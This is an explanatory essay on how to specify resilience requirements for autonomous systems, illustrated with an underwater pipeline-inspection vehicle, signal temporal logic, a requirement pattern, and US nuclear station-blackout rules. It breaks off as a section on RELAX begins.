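# Specifying Resilience Requirements for Autonomous Systems in Uncertain Environments

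## What does it mean to require resilience of an autonomous system?

A resilience requirement specifies how much of its service a system must maintain under adverse conditions, how far its performance may drop, and how quickly it must recover. Engineers have long written such requirements for power grids and aircraft. They are harder to write for autonomous systems because these systems operate in environments that nobody has fully described, often with no operator close enough to intervene.

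Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022), in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, describe an autonomous system as a combination of software, machines and people that can act with little or no human supervision. Examples include driverless cars, healthcare robots and uncrewed aircraft. For ships, Gorman and Payne (2019), in *Using Resilience to Inform Autonomous System Reliability Assessment*, distinguish an automated process, which runs without intervention, from an autonomous one, which governs itself by rules more abstract than the physical situation. An autopilot that holds a heading is automated, while a ship that detects ice, assesses how it affects the voyage and picks another route is autonomous.

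The absence of an operator affects what the requirements must cover. Makers of ordinary equipment specify a range of operating conditions and rely on the user to keep the equipment within it. A ship that spends weeks at sea without a crew has no such user. As Gorman and Payne point out, it has to protect itself across a much wider range of conditions than its designers expected in normal operation.

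### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) distinguishes requirements from specifications, terms that engineers often use interchangeably. It divides the world into the machine, which is the computer and software to be built, and the environment, which is the part of the world where the machine's effects will appear. A *requirement* states what must be true of the environment once the system is working. A *specification* describes how the machine behaves at its boundary with the environment, in terms of things the machine can sense or control. An *environment assumption* (the paper's term is "environment property") describes what the environment does regardless of the machine.

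Jackson and Zave's example is a turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants entries never to exceed payments. A programmer can't implement that directly, because the turnstile signals the computer when a visitor inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, but not when the visitor gets through. The computer also can't make anybody pay; it can only lock and unlock the barrier. Jackson and Zave therefore add two facts about turnstiles: every entry requires a separate push, and nobody can push a locked barrier. The programmer can then write a program that counts only coins and pushes, and keeps the barrier locked whenever the counts are equal.

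They limit the second fact to cases where the lock and unlock signals alternate. They don't know what the mechanism does after two lock signals in a row (it might ignore the extra one, or break), so they leave that case undescribed.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, puts the whole arrangement into one line. Write $E$ for the environment assumptions, $S$ for the specification and $R$ for the requirement. Then the engineer has to show that

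$$E, S \vdash R$$

which reads: from $E$ and $S$ together, one can deduce $R$. Jackson is particular about the word "deduce". If the engineer merely asserted that $E$ and $S$ imply $R$, that assertion would be one more claim about the world, smuggled in with nothing behind it. The deduction has to go through with no further knowledge of the environment.

Jackson's lift example shows how much can depend on $E$. A sensor turns on when the rising car comes within 8.25 inches of a floor, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor turns on stops the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is fine. If the brake wears until the car coasts 12 inches (an illustrative figure), the program still meets its specification, but the car stops 3.75 inches above the floor. Jackson counts such failures as errors in requirements engineering,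 since the programming was correct. Zave went further in a later account of their work, taking the view that requirements are only about the environment.

Leaving out $E$ altogether can make a requirement impossible to satisfy. Abeywickrama and colleagues illustrate this with a warehouse robot from a 2018 paper by Shahar Maoz and Jan Oliver Ringert. The robot must never hit a wall. In reactive synthesis, a computer constructs the control program directly from this requirement, and the program has to succeed against every behaviour of the surroundings that the assumptions allow. With no assumptions, walls can slide across the floor and hit the robot. No program can prevent that, so the synthesis tool reports that the requirement is unrealisable. A program exists once the specification includes the assumption that walls do not move, which a human engineer would take for granted.

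That line makes the robot buildable, but it also limits the guarantee. If somebody wheels a partition down the aisle, $E$ is false and the entailment no longer supports any conclusion about $R$, so the robot may or may not hit the partition.

For many systems, engineers do not need to specify what happens when $E$ fails, because it hardly ever does. A resilience requirement covers the cases where it does. In *Enforcing Resilience in Cyber-physical Systems via Equilibrium Verification at Runtime*, Camilli, Mirandola and Scandurra (2023) add a symbol $\Delta$ to the same relation for changes that affect the assumptions, and ask whether the system still meets constraints derived from the requirement after $\Delta$ has happened. To specify this, an engineer can broadly either weaken the assumptions in $E$, so that the original requirement must hold in more circumstances, or keep $E$ and set a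 less demanding requirement for the circumstances outside it. The second option is the idea behind *graceful degradation*, a controlled fall to a lower but still acceptable level of service.

### An underwater vehicle and what its designers do not know

Chu and Garlan (2024), in *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation*, use a simulated uncrewed underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline along the seabed and inspects it. The vehicle must keep the pipeline in view, and whenever it loses sight of the pipeline, it must regain it within five seconds by diving closer. Its thrusters must also deliver 100 newtons, enough to finish the mission on time. Chu and Garlan make the water turn murky and thrusters fail at random moments in the simulation.

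In Jackson and Zave's terms, the requirement $R$ is a condition on the environment, that the pipe is back in view within five seconds of each loss. The specification $S$ is that the software commands a dive towards the pipe's estimated position when the camera can no longer detect the pipe. $S$ brings about $R$ only if the thrusters turn commands into motion, the pipe lies roughly where the estimate puts it, and the camera can detect it at close range. Chu and Garlan's model of the environment covers the vehicle's motion, the thrust that each configuration of thrusters provides, and the estimated coordinates of the pipe, but not currents or fishing nets.

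People who call an environment "uncertain" can mean at least three things by it, and the vehicle runs into all of them.

- **A known quantity has an unknown value.** Everybody involved knows that visibility matters and what the word means. Nobody knows, before the dive, whether it will be 30 metres or 6.
- **A known event has an unknown frequency.** Thrusters fail. The designers have put that in the model, but they may have little idea whether to expect one failure in a hundred missions or one in ten.
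- **An event is missing from the model.** Suppose a drifting net wraps itself around the frame (an illustrative case). The model has no variable for nets, so there is neither a value to measure nor a frequency to estimate.

A system can measure an unknown value, at least while its sensors work, and estimate an unknown frequency by counting. Camilli and colleagues show how it can do both while it runs. Their example is a search-and-rescue robot whose designers have listed what may vary around it: light from 40 to 120,000 lux, smoke that is absent, thin or thick, and obstacles up to 10 metres away. The model represents unknown probabilities as parameters. As the robot gathers evidence, the software uses Bayes's theorem to update its estimate of each parameter and checks whether a requirement still holds, such as that the robot comes too close to a person in fewer than 5% of its runs.

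Bayesian updating cannot help a vehicle identify a net that its model doesn't include, because it only shifts belief among the possibilities already in the model. A vehicle dragging a net moves slowly, and its software will wrongly attribute the lost speed to weak thrusters. The software may then switch on more thrusters, which may not be the right response when the vehicle is caught in a net.

The boundaries between the three cases move as people learn. The net, for example, stops being an *unmodelled disturbance* once somebody adds it to the model. But designers can never know that they have finished. *Resilience and Antifragility of Autonomous Systems* (Burton, Calinescu and Mirandola, 2024), a report on a research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, treats incomplete models as normal for these systems. A draft standard, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2024), likewise lists "unknown-unknowns"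 among the things a resilient system may face. It advises understanding what the system has to deliver and how to restore it, whatever the source of the failure.

Designers can keep the problem manageable by drawing up an *operational design domain* (ODD), a description of the conditions the system is designed for. For a car, this might cover types of road, weather and time of day. For the underwater vehicle, it might be water with at least 5 metres of visibility and a current below half a metre per second (illustrative figures). Abeywickrama and colleagues observe that most automated driving systems under consideration for deployment depend on a carefully drawn ODD, because specifying good behaviour becomes intractable without one.

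An ODD is similar to $E$, but it states where the system is meant to be, and the system can leave it without anybody deciding that it should. When silt rises, the vehicle can be outside its domain at the same spot where it was inside a minute ago. Uncertainty also remains inside the ODD. For example, the UK Highway Code tells drivers not to pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. Abeywickrama and colleagues note that nobody can turn this rule into a specification without assuming something about how other drivers behave, and that a real driver may break any such assumption.

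### Four definitions of resilience

So far "resilience" has carried its everyday meaning. The literature has several technical ones, and they can give different verdicts on the same vehicle.

The broadest definition comes from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) working group on resilience. INCOSE's *resilient systems* page defines resilience as the ability of an engineered system to provide required capability when facing adversity, which is anything that might degrade that capability. *System Resilience*, by Brtis, Cureton and colleagues, divides this ability into avoiding, withstanding and recovering from adversity. It acknowledges that some practitioners would count only what happens after the adversity strikes. The working group also counts avoidance, so a vehicle that stays in harbour because of a storm forecast may be showing resilience. Brtis and colleagues also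 distinguish adversity from *stress*, which is whatever acts on the system directly. A flooded connector and a damaged cable are different adversities, but both may cause the same stress, a loss of power.

This definition depends almost entirely on the word "required". ISO/IEC's draft adds a note that what people require of a system under adversity can differ from what they require in normal operation. A vehicle that surfaces and waits whenever it gets into difficulty is resilient if the required capability in bad conditions is "do not lose the vehicle", but not if it is "finish the inspection". The definition leaves that choice to whoever writes the requirement, which seems right, but nobody can test for resilience until somebody has made the choice. Other official definitions specify more of what is required. The glossary of the US standards institute NIST has several, and one, for information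 systems, permits a "degraded or debilitated state" as long as the essential capabilities continue and the system recovers in time for the mission.

The computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie defined resilience as the persistence of dependability when facing changes, and Camilli and colleagues use his definition. Dependability is the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. Unlike INCOSE's definition, Laprie's includes changes that aren't hostile, so a software update or a new type of pipe counts as much as a storm does. It also requires that somebody can show the system is resilient, because trust in its service must be justified. A vehicle that comes through a storm by luck has kept up its service, but nobody had good grounds for relying on it.

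*An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2022) aims for a definition of resilience that a computer can check. (Cyber-physical systems are those in which software controls physical processes.) After a violation, a required property must hold again within a time $\alpha$ (*recoverability*) and then keep holding for at least a time $\beta$ (*durability*). The follow-up paper, *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), restates the idea and makes clear that a recorded behaviour must meet both limits to count as resilient. The Dagstuhl participants similarly proposed defining resilience with measures from control theory such as settling time, which is how long a disturbed quantity takes to return to its proper value and stay there.

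Other researchers who use temporal logic measure resilience by the size of the disturbance instead. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems* (Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani, 2024) defines a system's resilience as the largest disturbance under which every possible trajectory of the system still satisfies the requirement. Resilience is then a number, so one vehicle might tolerate sideways pushes up to a certain strength and another up to twice that.

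The last two definitions can give different results for the same dive. Let the property be that the pipe is in view, and let $\alpha$ be 5 seconds and $\beta$ 30 seconds (the 30 is illustrative). Suppose a cloud of silt hides the pipe. The vehicle dives below the cloud, finds the pipe again after three seconds, and keeps it in view for the next two minutes. Chen and colleagues would call this behaviour resilient, with two seconds to spare. Saoud and colleagues would say that the vehicle does not tolerate silt of that density, because it violated the requirement that "the pipe is always in view". If even the thinnest cloud hides the pipe for a moment, the vehicle's resilience on their measure is zero, however quickly it recovers.

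Part of this disagreement disappears because an engineer can use the five-second rule itself as the requirement in Saoud and colleagues' measure, and a three-second loss is then no violation. The rest is about what to judge. Chen and colleagues judge recorded behaviour, one dive at a time, while Saoud and colleagues judge a system by everything that disturbances up to a given size could do to it. One good recovery is weak evidence that the vehicle will recover from the next cloud, and tolerance of a large disturbance does not show what happens just beyond that size, where the vehicle might lose the pipe permanently. It seems better to treat both measures as narrower ways of specifying INCOSE's "required capability" than to choose between them.

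### Robustness, fault tolerance, reliability, antifragility

Four other terms appear in the same documents, and a requirement for one of them can easily be mistaken for a resilience requirement.

ISO/IEC's draft defines *robustness* as the ability of a system to function correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. In slides published by the US aviation regulator, FAA (2022), the resilience researcher David Woods defines it more narrowly, as the ability to handle disruptions that designers have modelled well. He lists robustness alongside rebound after a shock, "graceful extensibility" (the capacity to stretch when events exceed what the system was ready for), and the capacity to keep adapting over many cycles of change. A vehicle that holds its course in any current up to half a metre per second is robust to those currents. Whether it is resilient also depends on how it responds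 to a current of one metre per second and to the net.

*Fault tolerance* means continuing to function with certain faults present. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of the field, defines a fault as a deviation in the signals of a sensor, an actuator or the software, and an error as the resulting mistake in the system's estimate of its own state. A failure occurs when errors spread until they violate a condition critical to safety or to the mission. A spare thruster interrupts this progression from fault to failure, but it doesn't help in murky water, where the pipe may stay out of sight even though every component of the vehicle is working perfectly. Fault tolerance is one means to resilience, for problems that appear inside the machine.

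Gorman and Payne describe *reliability* as the probability that a part functions to the expected level when used under conditions within a stated range. Engineers traditionally calculate it with a fault tree, a diagram that combines the failures of components into the failure of the whole. Gorman and Payne object that a fault tree treats the likelihood and severity of a failure separately. In an autonomous system the two are generally linked, because the system senses the trouble and reacts, which changes how severe it becomes. A more reliable system can also be less resilient. For example, one vehicle might lose the pipe only once a year but never find it again, while another loses it ten times a day but returns to it within two seconds each time. An operator might reasonably want either.

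Burton and colleagues report that a working group at the Dagstuhl seminar defined *antifragility* as a system's ability to improve its own resilience as it runs. A vehicle that refines its search pattern after every silt cloud would be an example. The group stressed that an antifragile system need not be resilient yet, as long as its resilience is improving. Antifragility is therefore awkward to require. The usual processes for setting requirements assume that engineers can fully specify a system's functions before it enters service, and Abeywickrama and colleagues report that current standards do not accommodate systems whose functions change afterwards.

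### Writing the five-second rule in signal temporal logic

A computer can check a requirement such as "regain sight of the pipe within five seconds" only after somebody has defined what counts as sight and when the five seconds start. Much of the work on resilience requirements uses *signal temporal logic* (STL) for this, a formal language for statements about how measured quantities change over time.

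STL formulas describe *signals*. A signal records one or more numbers at each moment, such as the distance to the pipe, the visibility or the thrust. The simplest formula compares a signal with a threshold, for example $\text{distance} < 10$. We can combine formulas with "and", "not" and "if … then", and use three operators to state when they must hold. Each operator has a time window $[a,b]$, measured in seconds from the present moment.

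- *Always*, $\square_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$: the formula $\varphi$ holds at every moment in the window. $\square_{[0,1]}\,(\text{thrust} > 100)$ demands more than 100 newtons throughout the next second.
- *Eventually*, $\lozenge_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$: there is at least one moment in the window at which $\varphi$ holds.
- *Until*, $\varphi_1\,\mathcal{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2$: $\varphi_2$ becomes true at some moment in the window, and $\varphi_1$ holds up to that moment. One could use it to demand that the vehicle keep its lights on until it has found the pipe, and that it find the pipe within five seconds.

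"Until" is the basic operator of the three. "Eventually $\varphi$" is "until" with a first part that is trivially true, and "always $\varphi$" means that "not $\varphi$" never happens in the window. The five-second rule, with distances in metres, comes out as

$$\square\,\bigl(\text{visibility} < 20 \;\rightarrow\; \lozenge_{[0,5]}\,(\text{distance} < 10)\bigr)$$

At every moment, if visibility is below 20 metres, then at some point in the next five seconds the vehicle is less than 10 metres from the pipe. Chu and Garlan write the part inside the large brackets. The "always" in front expresses their "every time", and it covers the whole mission because it has no time window.

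STL also defines a *robustness value*, which measures by how much a recorded behaviour satisfies a formula (a positive value) or violates it (a negative value). This value describes a single recording, whereas robustness in the previous pages is a property of a system. For a threshold, the value is the signed distance from the threshold. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "always" takes the lowest value in its window, and "eventually" takes the highest. In Chu and Garlan's thruster example, thrust must always be more than 100 newtons. Readings of 110 and then 80 give values of 10 and −20, so the robustness value is −20.

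The same arithmetic works for the pipe. Suppose visibility falls to 12 metres and the vehicle dives to within 8.5 metres of the pipe in under five seconds (these and later numbers are illustrative). The value of an "if … then" formula is the larger of the margin by which its condition fails to apply and the margin by which its consequence holds. Here the condition applies by 8 metres, which gives −8, and the consequence holds by 1.5 metres, so the rule holds at that moment by 1.5 metres. If the vehicle had come no closer than 13 metres, the value would have been −3. The value of the outer "always" is the lowest such value over the whole mission.

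The robustness value needs careful interpretation. With visibility at 19.9 metres and a closest approach of 13 metres, the value is −0.1, which suggests that the vehicle barely failed the requirement, although it stayed 3 metres too far away. The arithmetic is correct because slightly clearer water would have removed the obligation to dive. The value also does not measure how much disturbance the vehicle can take, an objection that Saoud and colleagues make in general terms. It applies a fixed margin to the recorded path and ignores how the system moves, whereas a real disturbance acts on the motion and its effect builds up. For example, a current that carries the vehicle away from the pipe at half a metre per second shifts it by 2.5 metres in five seconds, more than enough to use up a margin of 1.5 metres.

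The formula also differs from the requirement it stands for. The vehicle is required to see the pipe, but the formula specifies only that the vehicle be within 10 metres of the pipe. The two are equivalent only if the camera can make out a pipe at that range. If visibility is 4 metres and the vehicle hovers 9 metres away, the formula is satisfied with a metre to spare, but the camera shows only silt.

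## What must a resilience requirement contain?

An engineer can write a precise formula and still leave out much of what a requirement needs. The sentence "the vehicle shall be resilient to poor visibility" leaves out even more, including how murky the water may get, for how long, and what the vehicle must still do in it. *Patterns for Resilience Requirements* (Brtis, McEvilley and Pennock, 2021) proposes a standard sentence with eight blanks for the engineer to fill in. A *system* meets an *adversity*, which puts a *stress* on the system and so affects a *capability*. The system must then reach a *target* on some *metric* over a stated *timeframe* and within stated *constraints*.

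### Where the slots come from

Several of the slots follow from INCOSE's definition of resilience, which mentions a capability, its required level and an adversity, and implies a system. Brtis and colleagues added a slot for stress. They then derived the timeframe slot from their sketch of a system in trouble, which plots the stress, the capability delivered and the capability required over time.

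Brtis and colleagues also worked backwards from eight existing requirements. Three cover emergency core cooling, loss of coolant and loss of alternating-current power in nuclear reactors. Two cover aircraft electrical systems and the protection of aircraft against intense radio fields. The others cover a hospital's emergency power, the protection of Ethernet networks and the lifeboat of the International Space Station. The elements they took from the definition do not include constraints or the resilience metric, but their phrase-by-phrase labelling of the hospital requirement includes both.

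Eight examples are a small sample, and none applies to a machine that chooses its own actions. Brtis and colleagues also report no trial showing that engineers write better requirements with the pattern than without it. The case for the pattern depends on whether each slot fills a real gap, which anyone can check by leaving one empty.

In SysML, a widely used language for modelling systems, a standard requirement has an identifier and a block of text, and software can't easily tell whether the text mentions a timeframe. Brtis and colleagues therefore also give the pattern as a data structure and as an extension to SysML, with a separate field for each element. A tool could then flag an empty field, but it wouldn't catch an unreasonable entry.

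### The hospital requirement

In the hospital example, bad weather (the adversity) cuts off good-quality power from outside (the stress), which affects the circuits that supply life-support equipment. The hospital must bring backup power of normal quality to all of those circuits within 300 milliseconds, and must manage for up to 72 hours without maintenance or outside resources.

The two times rule out different designs. A diesel generator takes seconds to start, so the hospital needs batteries or something similar to meet the 300-millisecond limit. Batteries that last a few minutes cannot meet the 72-hour requirement, so the hospital needs the generator as well. The constraint on outside resources determines the size of the fuel tank. If the generator burns 200 litres an hour (an illustrative figure), the hospital has to store 14,400 litres on site. Without that constraint, a supplier could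 install a small tank and rely on fuel deliveries that the same storm may block.

The word "all" matters as well, because a design that restores 95% of the circuits fails.

Even this requirement has gaps. It calls for power within an "initial" 300 milliseconds, so a supplier might argue that a two-second interruption on the second day, when power switches from one generator to another, doesn't count. "Adverse weather" has no upper limit, so it includes a flood that fills the generator room.

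### A full requirement for the underwater vehicle

The same pattern can replace the sentence about poor visibility. Apart from the five seconds and the 20 metres, the numbers here are illustrative:

> When suspended silt reduces visibility to between 5 and 20 metres, for up to ten minutes at a time and up to twelve times in a six-hour dive, the vehicle, with its production camera and lights, shall regain sight of the pipe within five seconds of every loss. It shall do this without help from the surface and without coming within 1 metre of the pipe.

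Each slot blocks a way of passing the test with an inadequate vehicle.

| Slot | Entry for the vehicle | What a supplier could do if the slot were empty |
|---|---|---|
| System | The vehicle with its production camera and lights | Run the trial with a better camera than the one on sale |
| Adversity | Suspended silt | Test in clear water at dusk, where switching on the lights is enough |
| Stress | Visibility of 5 to 20 metres | Test only at 19 metres |
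| Capability | Seeing the pipe | Hold depth and heading perfectly while filming silt |
| Timeframe | Ten minutes at a time, twelve times in six hours | Test one brief cloud with a full battery |
| Constraints | No help from the surface; at least 1 metre from the pipe | Let an operator steer, or find the pipe by bumping into it |
| Metric | Time from each loss until the pipe is back in view | Report the average time |
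| Target | Five seconds | Describe forty seconds as "prompt" |

The average in the second-to-last row can hide a very slow recovery. If the vehicle recovers in one second nine times and in forty seconds the tenth time, its average is 4.9 seconds, which looks like a pass.

These gaps matter most when one organisation buys the system from another. ISO/IEC's draft advises the buyer and supplier to agree on acceptance criteria for capability under adversity. A buyer who discovers a missing slot during the acceptance trial has little basis for challenging the supplier.

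The pattern does not include a method for meeting the requirement. Chu and Garlan word the five-second rule so that the vehicle must regain contact "by diving deeper toward the pipeline", which excludes a vehicle that finds the pipe some other way. They also consider changing the requirement so that the vehicle would float to the surface when visibility gets too low. Diving therefore belongs in the specification rather than the requirement.

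Filling in every slot also gives the requirement exact limits. At a visibility of 4.9 metres, this requirement no longer applies to the vehicle, so an engineer who wants some lower level of service there has to specify it separately.

### Why the metric is often not the capability

Brtis and colleagues found that the resilience metric often differs from the measure of the capability itself. An electrician measures the hospital's power in volts and kilowatts, but the resilience requirement sets a time limit in milliseconds. Resilience concerns how the level of a capability changes after a stress, so the metric usually describes the length of the dip, its depth or the total loss.

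Different metrics can rank the same two vehicles differently. Suppose that in a two-hour dive one vehicle loses the pipe 60 times for four seconds each, and another loses it once for 200 seconds (illustrative figures). The second vehicle has the pipe in view for slightly more of the dive, 97.2% compared with 96.7%, but its one loss exceeds the five-second rule by more than three minutes, while the first vehicle meets the rule every time. An operator looking for cracks might care more about the long loss, because it leaves a whole length of pipe uninspected.

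In *System Resilience*, Brtis and colleagues list ten candidate metrics, including the longest outage, the deepest outage and the cost to an opponent. One metric sums the ratio of the capability provided to the minimum needed over time. It lets a surplus cancel a shortage, so thrusters that deliver 200 newtons for ten minutes and nothing for the next ten score the same as thrusters that deliver a steady 100 newtons for all twenty.

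They suggest that an engineer who can use only one metric choose the expected availability of the required capability, which is the chance that the system delivers the required level, weighted by the probability of each scenario. This metric is close to the definition of resilience and doesn't reward capability above the required level. But it needs a probability for every scenario, and designers of the underwater vehicle may not know how often silt clouds occur, let alone nets. The longest outage needs no probabilities, so it seems safer when designers lack good data on the surroundings.

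A worse reason for a metric to differ from the capability is that the capability is hard to measure. Chu and Garlan's formula uses distance to the pipe as a proxy for sight of it, which causes the problem described earlier. *System Resilience* requires a "determination method" along with the metric in its version of the pattern. For the vehicle, the engineer might specify that an inspector reviews the video and decides when the pipe is back in view. If the vehicle's own software were used instead, it would pass even if it mistook a shadow for the pipe.

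### Slots that change during a mission

In the longer form of their pattern, Brtis and colleagues treat most of the slots as functions of time: the system's mode and state, the adversity, the stress, the required capability, the constraints and the target. This is necessary in the hospital example, where the circuits may be dead for the first 300 milliseconds but must have full power from then on.

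The underwater vehicle does not need to see the pipe on its way down or home, so the required capability depends on its mode. Its state also changes, so a dive towards the pipe in the sixth hour draws on a nearly empty battery. The stress from silt may be worst in the first minute, before the silt settles. A requirement with one fixed value per slot must use either the harshest value, which makes the vehicle more expensive, or a typical value, which leaves the worst minutes uncovered.

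Constraints can also change over time. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered reactor operators to plan a three-phase response to a long loss of power, as NRC's *Station Blackout Mitigation Strategies* (2013) describes. At first, operators may use only installed equipment. Later they may add portable equipment stored on site, and finally they may bring in resources from elsewhere, which must be enough to keep the fuel cool indefinitely. Banning outside help throughout would have forced every plant to store supplies for an unlimited emergency, while allowing it from the start would have let plants depend on roads that an earthquake might have destroyed.

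### Starting from the goals of the mission

The pattern has a place to record an adversity but no procedure for finding one. In *Autonomy Requirements Engineering*, Vassev and Hinchey (2013) start from the mission's purpose and ask what could prevent the mission from achieving it. They developed the method with the European Space Agency and applied it to BepiColombo, a mission to put two spacecraft into orbit around Mercury.

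The engineer first models the mission's goals, such as placing both craft in orbit, along with the surroundings, the problems there and the parties involved. The engineer then goes through a general list of what autonomous systems need, adapted to that type of mission. The list includes knowledge, monitoring, adaptability, robustness and resilience, along with "self-*" objectives such as self-protection. Merging the model with the list produces alternative objectives for the spacecraft to pursue when something threatens the original goal. Around Mercury, one threat is intense solar radiation, and the spacecraft can respond by shading its instruments, switching them off or using its engines to move away.

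Vassev and Hinchey write the result in a formal language called KnowLang. For one of the two orbiters, an outside radiation reading above 50 counts as high. If the reading is high but below 90, the orbiter shades its instruments and turns off electronics. At 90 or above, it moves up with a probability of 0.5, moves down with a probability of 0.4, and otherwise lets its reasoning software generate an action. The software recalculates the probabilities after each action, based on what happened.

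An analyst applying the same steps to the underwater vehicle would start with the goal of inspecting the pipe, identify silt as a threat and list options such as diving closer, waiting or switching to sonar. This helps to find adversities that belong in the pattern and to check that the vehicle has some response to each. But the output is mostly a specification in Jackson and Zave's sense, and it does not establish how much science the mission may lose or how soon the instruments must be working again.

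The radiation example shows what can go wrong without those slots. Under the formula, the orbiter achieves its self-protection goal when it is in polar orbit and the outside radiation reading is no longer high. Shading the instruments protects them but does not reduce the radiation outside, so an orbiter can be perfectly protected without achieving the goal. The formula tests the surroundings, when it should test whether the instruments survive and work.

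For resilience, the case study specifies only that the spacecraft must be resilient to magnetic field changes, which is as empty as the sentence about poor visibility. Vassev and Hinchey propose treating resilience as a "soft goal", one that a system meets to a sufficient degree, and they acknowledge that such a goal has no clear-cut condition for success. The engineer must set the desired degree, for example with a probability. In the pattern of Brtis and colleagues, the metric and the target specify this degree. The two methods therefore fit together fairly well, with the engineer building the goal model first and then filling in the pattern's slots.

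### Naming the stress instead of the cause

The pattern requires a named adversity. One objection is that systems often most need resilience against events nobody anticipated, which can't be named in advance.

A requirement can partly account for unforeseen causes by specifying the stress they put on the system. A storm, a careless digger and a cyberattack can all cut a hospital's power line, and the life-support circuits lose power in the same way each time. A hospital that can run for 72 hours without outside power is ready for all three, and for other causes of power loss that its designers never considered. The ISO/IEC draft that became a full standard in June 2026 likewise notes that knowing the nature of an adversity is not always possible or necessary.

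Engineers who defend systems against cyberattack have a particular reason to like the idea, because attackers will look for methods the defenders did not list. *Secure Cyber Resilient Engineering* (McDermott, Beling and Clifford, 2025) advises engineers to observe the system rather than the adversary, and to use common means of mitigation and recovery "regardless of cause, where possible". Engineers can then specify and test properties such as the time to detect a problem and the division of control between people and automation, without guessing who is attacking or how.

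The words "where possible" are necessary, as US nuclear regulation shows. Decades ago, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) specified a requirement by its stress, and it later found something that stress did not cover. The rule is one of the eight examples behind the pattern. *Loss of all alternating current power*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires a reactor to withstand a "station blackout" for a specified duration and recover from it. A station blackout is a loss of AC power from both the grid and the plant's own emergency generators, whatever the cause.

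The cause of a power loss still affects the requirement through the specified duration. That duration depends on four factors, and two of them vary with the cause, namely how often a plant is likely to lose outside power and how long the power will probably take to return. According to NRC, the staff considered faults in the grid and the switchyard, and severe weather. They left out fires, floods and earthquakes as too unlikely to matter. Plants without an alternative AC source typically had a specified duration of four hours.

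Within those limits, the rule worked. A later study found that the rule had removed about 75% of the known risk from blackouts, cutting the average estimated frequency of core damage from 4.2 to 1 per 100,000 reactor-years. But the known risk covered only the causes the staff had considered.

In March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in Japan, and then a tsunami knocked out all AC power at five of its six units. The US rule did not apply there, but the accident violated several of its assumptions at once. The rule assumed that a blackout would affect only one unit at a site. It also assumed that the station batteries would keep supplying their circuits, but units 1 and 2 lost DC power early on. The operators lost the ability to cool unit 1 after several hours, unit 3 after about 36 hours and unit 2 after about 70.

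The stress "no AC power" was correct but incomplete. An engineer who had planned only for that would have been short of batteries, time, and staff for five units. A flood, unlike a fallen power line, can disable the power source and its backup together.

The NRC responded by broadening the stress and removing the assumptions about its cause. In 2012 it ordered operators to assume that AC power would not come back, that every unit on the site was affected and that the existing emergency generators were unavailable. NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) turned the order into a general rule. Under the current text in the eCFR, most plants must plan for a loss of all AC power combined with a loss of normal access to the ultimate heat sink, usually the body of water that carries away the reactor's heat.

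This requirement is much better, but it still has limits. The guidance for the 2012 order retained the assumption that batteries would continue to power their circuits, even though batteries had failed at Fukushima. The NRC also conceded that nobody could guarantee the additional equipment would survive every extreme event.

Even if a requirement describes the stress on the underwater vehicle as "visibility of 10 metres", the cause of the poor visibility can still matter. At dusk the vehicle can switch on its lights, but in silt the lights may reduce visibility further because the particles scatter light back into the camera. An engineer can account for this difference by describing the stress in more detail, such as how strongly the water scatters light, but only after learning that scattering matters.

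Combinations of stresses are harder to deal with. Five stresses can combine in 26 ways, even before accounting for differences in their strength and timing. The NRC avoided that problem by choosing one severe combination and requiring plants to cope with it. A buyer of the vehicle could similarly require it to reach the surface with no visibility and half its thrust, whatever the cause. That would cover many accidents that nobody has imagined. But the requirement would not apply if, for example, a drifting net left the thrusters and camera working but added more drag than the vehicle could overcome.

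## How can a requirement say how far performance may fall?

To allow graceful degradation, an engineer has to specify how much worse than normal the system may perform, for example when the underwater vehicle meets water with less than 5 metres of visibility. Researchers have proposed several ways to write this down since the early 1990s. These methods differ mainly in whether an engineer chooses the lower level of service in advance or the system chooses it while running.

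### One specification for each set of conditions

Herlihy and Wing (1991), in *Specifying graceful degradation*, proposed writing a family of specifications. The engineer lists the constraints that a program can satisfy when nothing has gone wrong, then specifies the behaviour allowed under each set of constraints. While the program can satisfy the strongest set, it follows the preferred specification. If the environment changes so that it can satisfy only a weaker set, it may also behave in ways that the preferred specification rules out.

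Two constraints give four specifications for the underwater vehicle. The values (5 and 15 seconds, 100 and 50 newtons) come from Chu and Garlan's example, but the arrangement is illustrative.

| Constraints that hold | Time allowed to regain sight of the pipe | Thrust required |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility of at least 5 metres, all thrusters working | 5 seconds | 100 newtons |
| All thrusters working | 15 seconds | 100 newtons |
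| Visibility of at least 5 metres | 5 seconds | 50 newtons |
| Neither | 15 seconds | 50 newtons |

Herlihy and Wing call such a family a *relaxation lattice*. A lattice is an ordering in which any two members have a nearest common member above them and another below, even if the two cannot be ranked against each other. The two middle rows cannot be ranked because one has a looser deadline and the other a lower thrust. The top row is stricter than both, and the bottom row is looser.

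Designers of distributed systems, in which many computers share the work, still use the idea. Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007) point out that a fault-tolerant system is correct only while the number of simultaneous failures stays within an assumed limit. Beyond that limit, the system may become completely unavailable, so they wrote three specifications for meaningful behaviour in such cases. Designers can also choose to relax a requirement to gain speed. In *Relaxation for Efficient Asynchronous Queues* (2025), several computers keep copies of one queue. If the queue must release items in strict order of arrival, each removal has to wait for a message to travel to the other computers and back. With a looser order, most removals need only local computation, and the designer can tune how much order to give up for speed.

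A lattice specifies exactly what the system must do in each listed case, which makes it attractive for a contract. But the number of cases doubles with every constraint, so ten constraints give 1,024 cases. The lattice also covers only the constraints that somebody thought of, so a vehicle caught in a drifting net might still have to meet the requirements in the top row.

### RELAX: requirements with "as possible" in them

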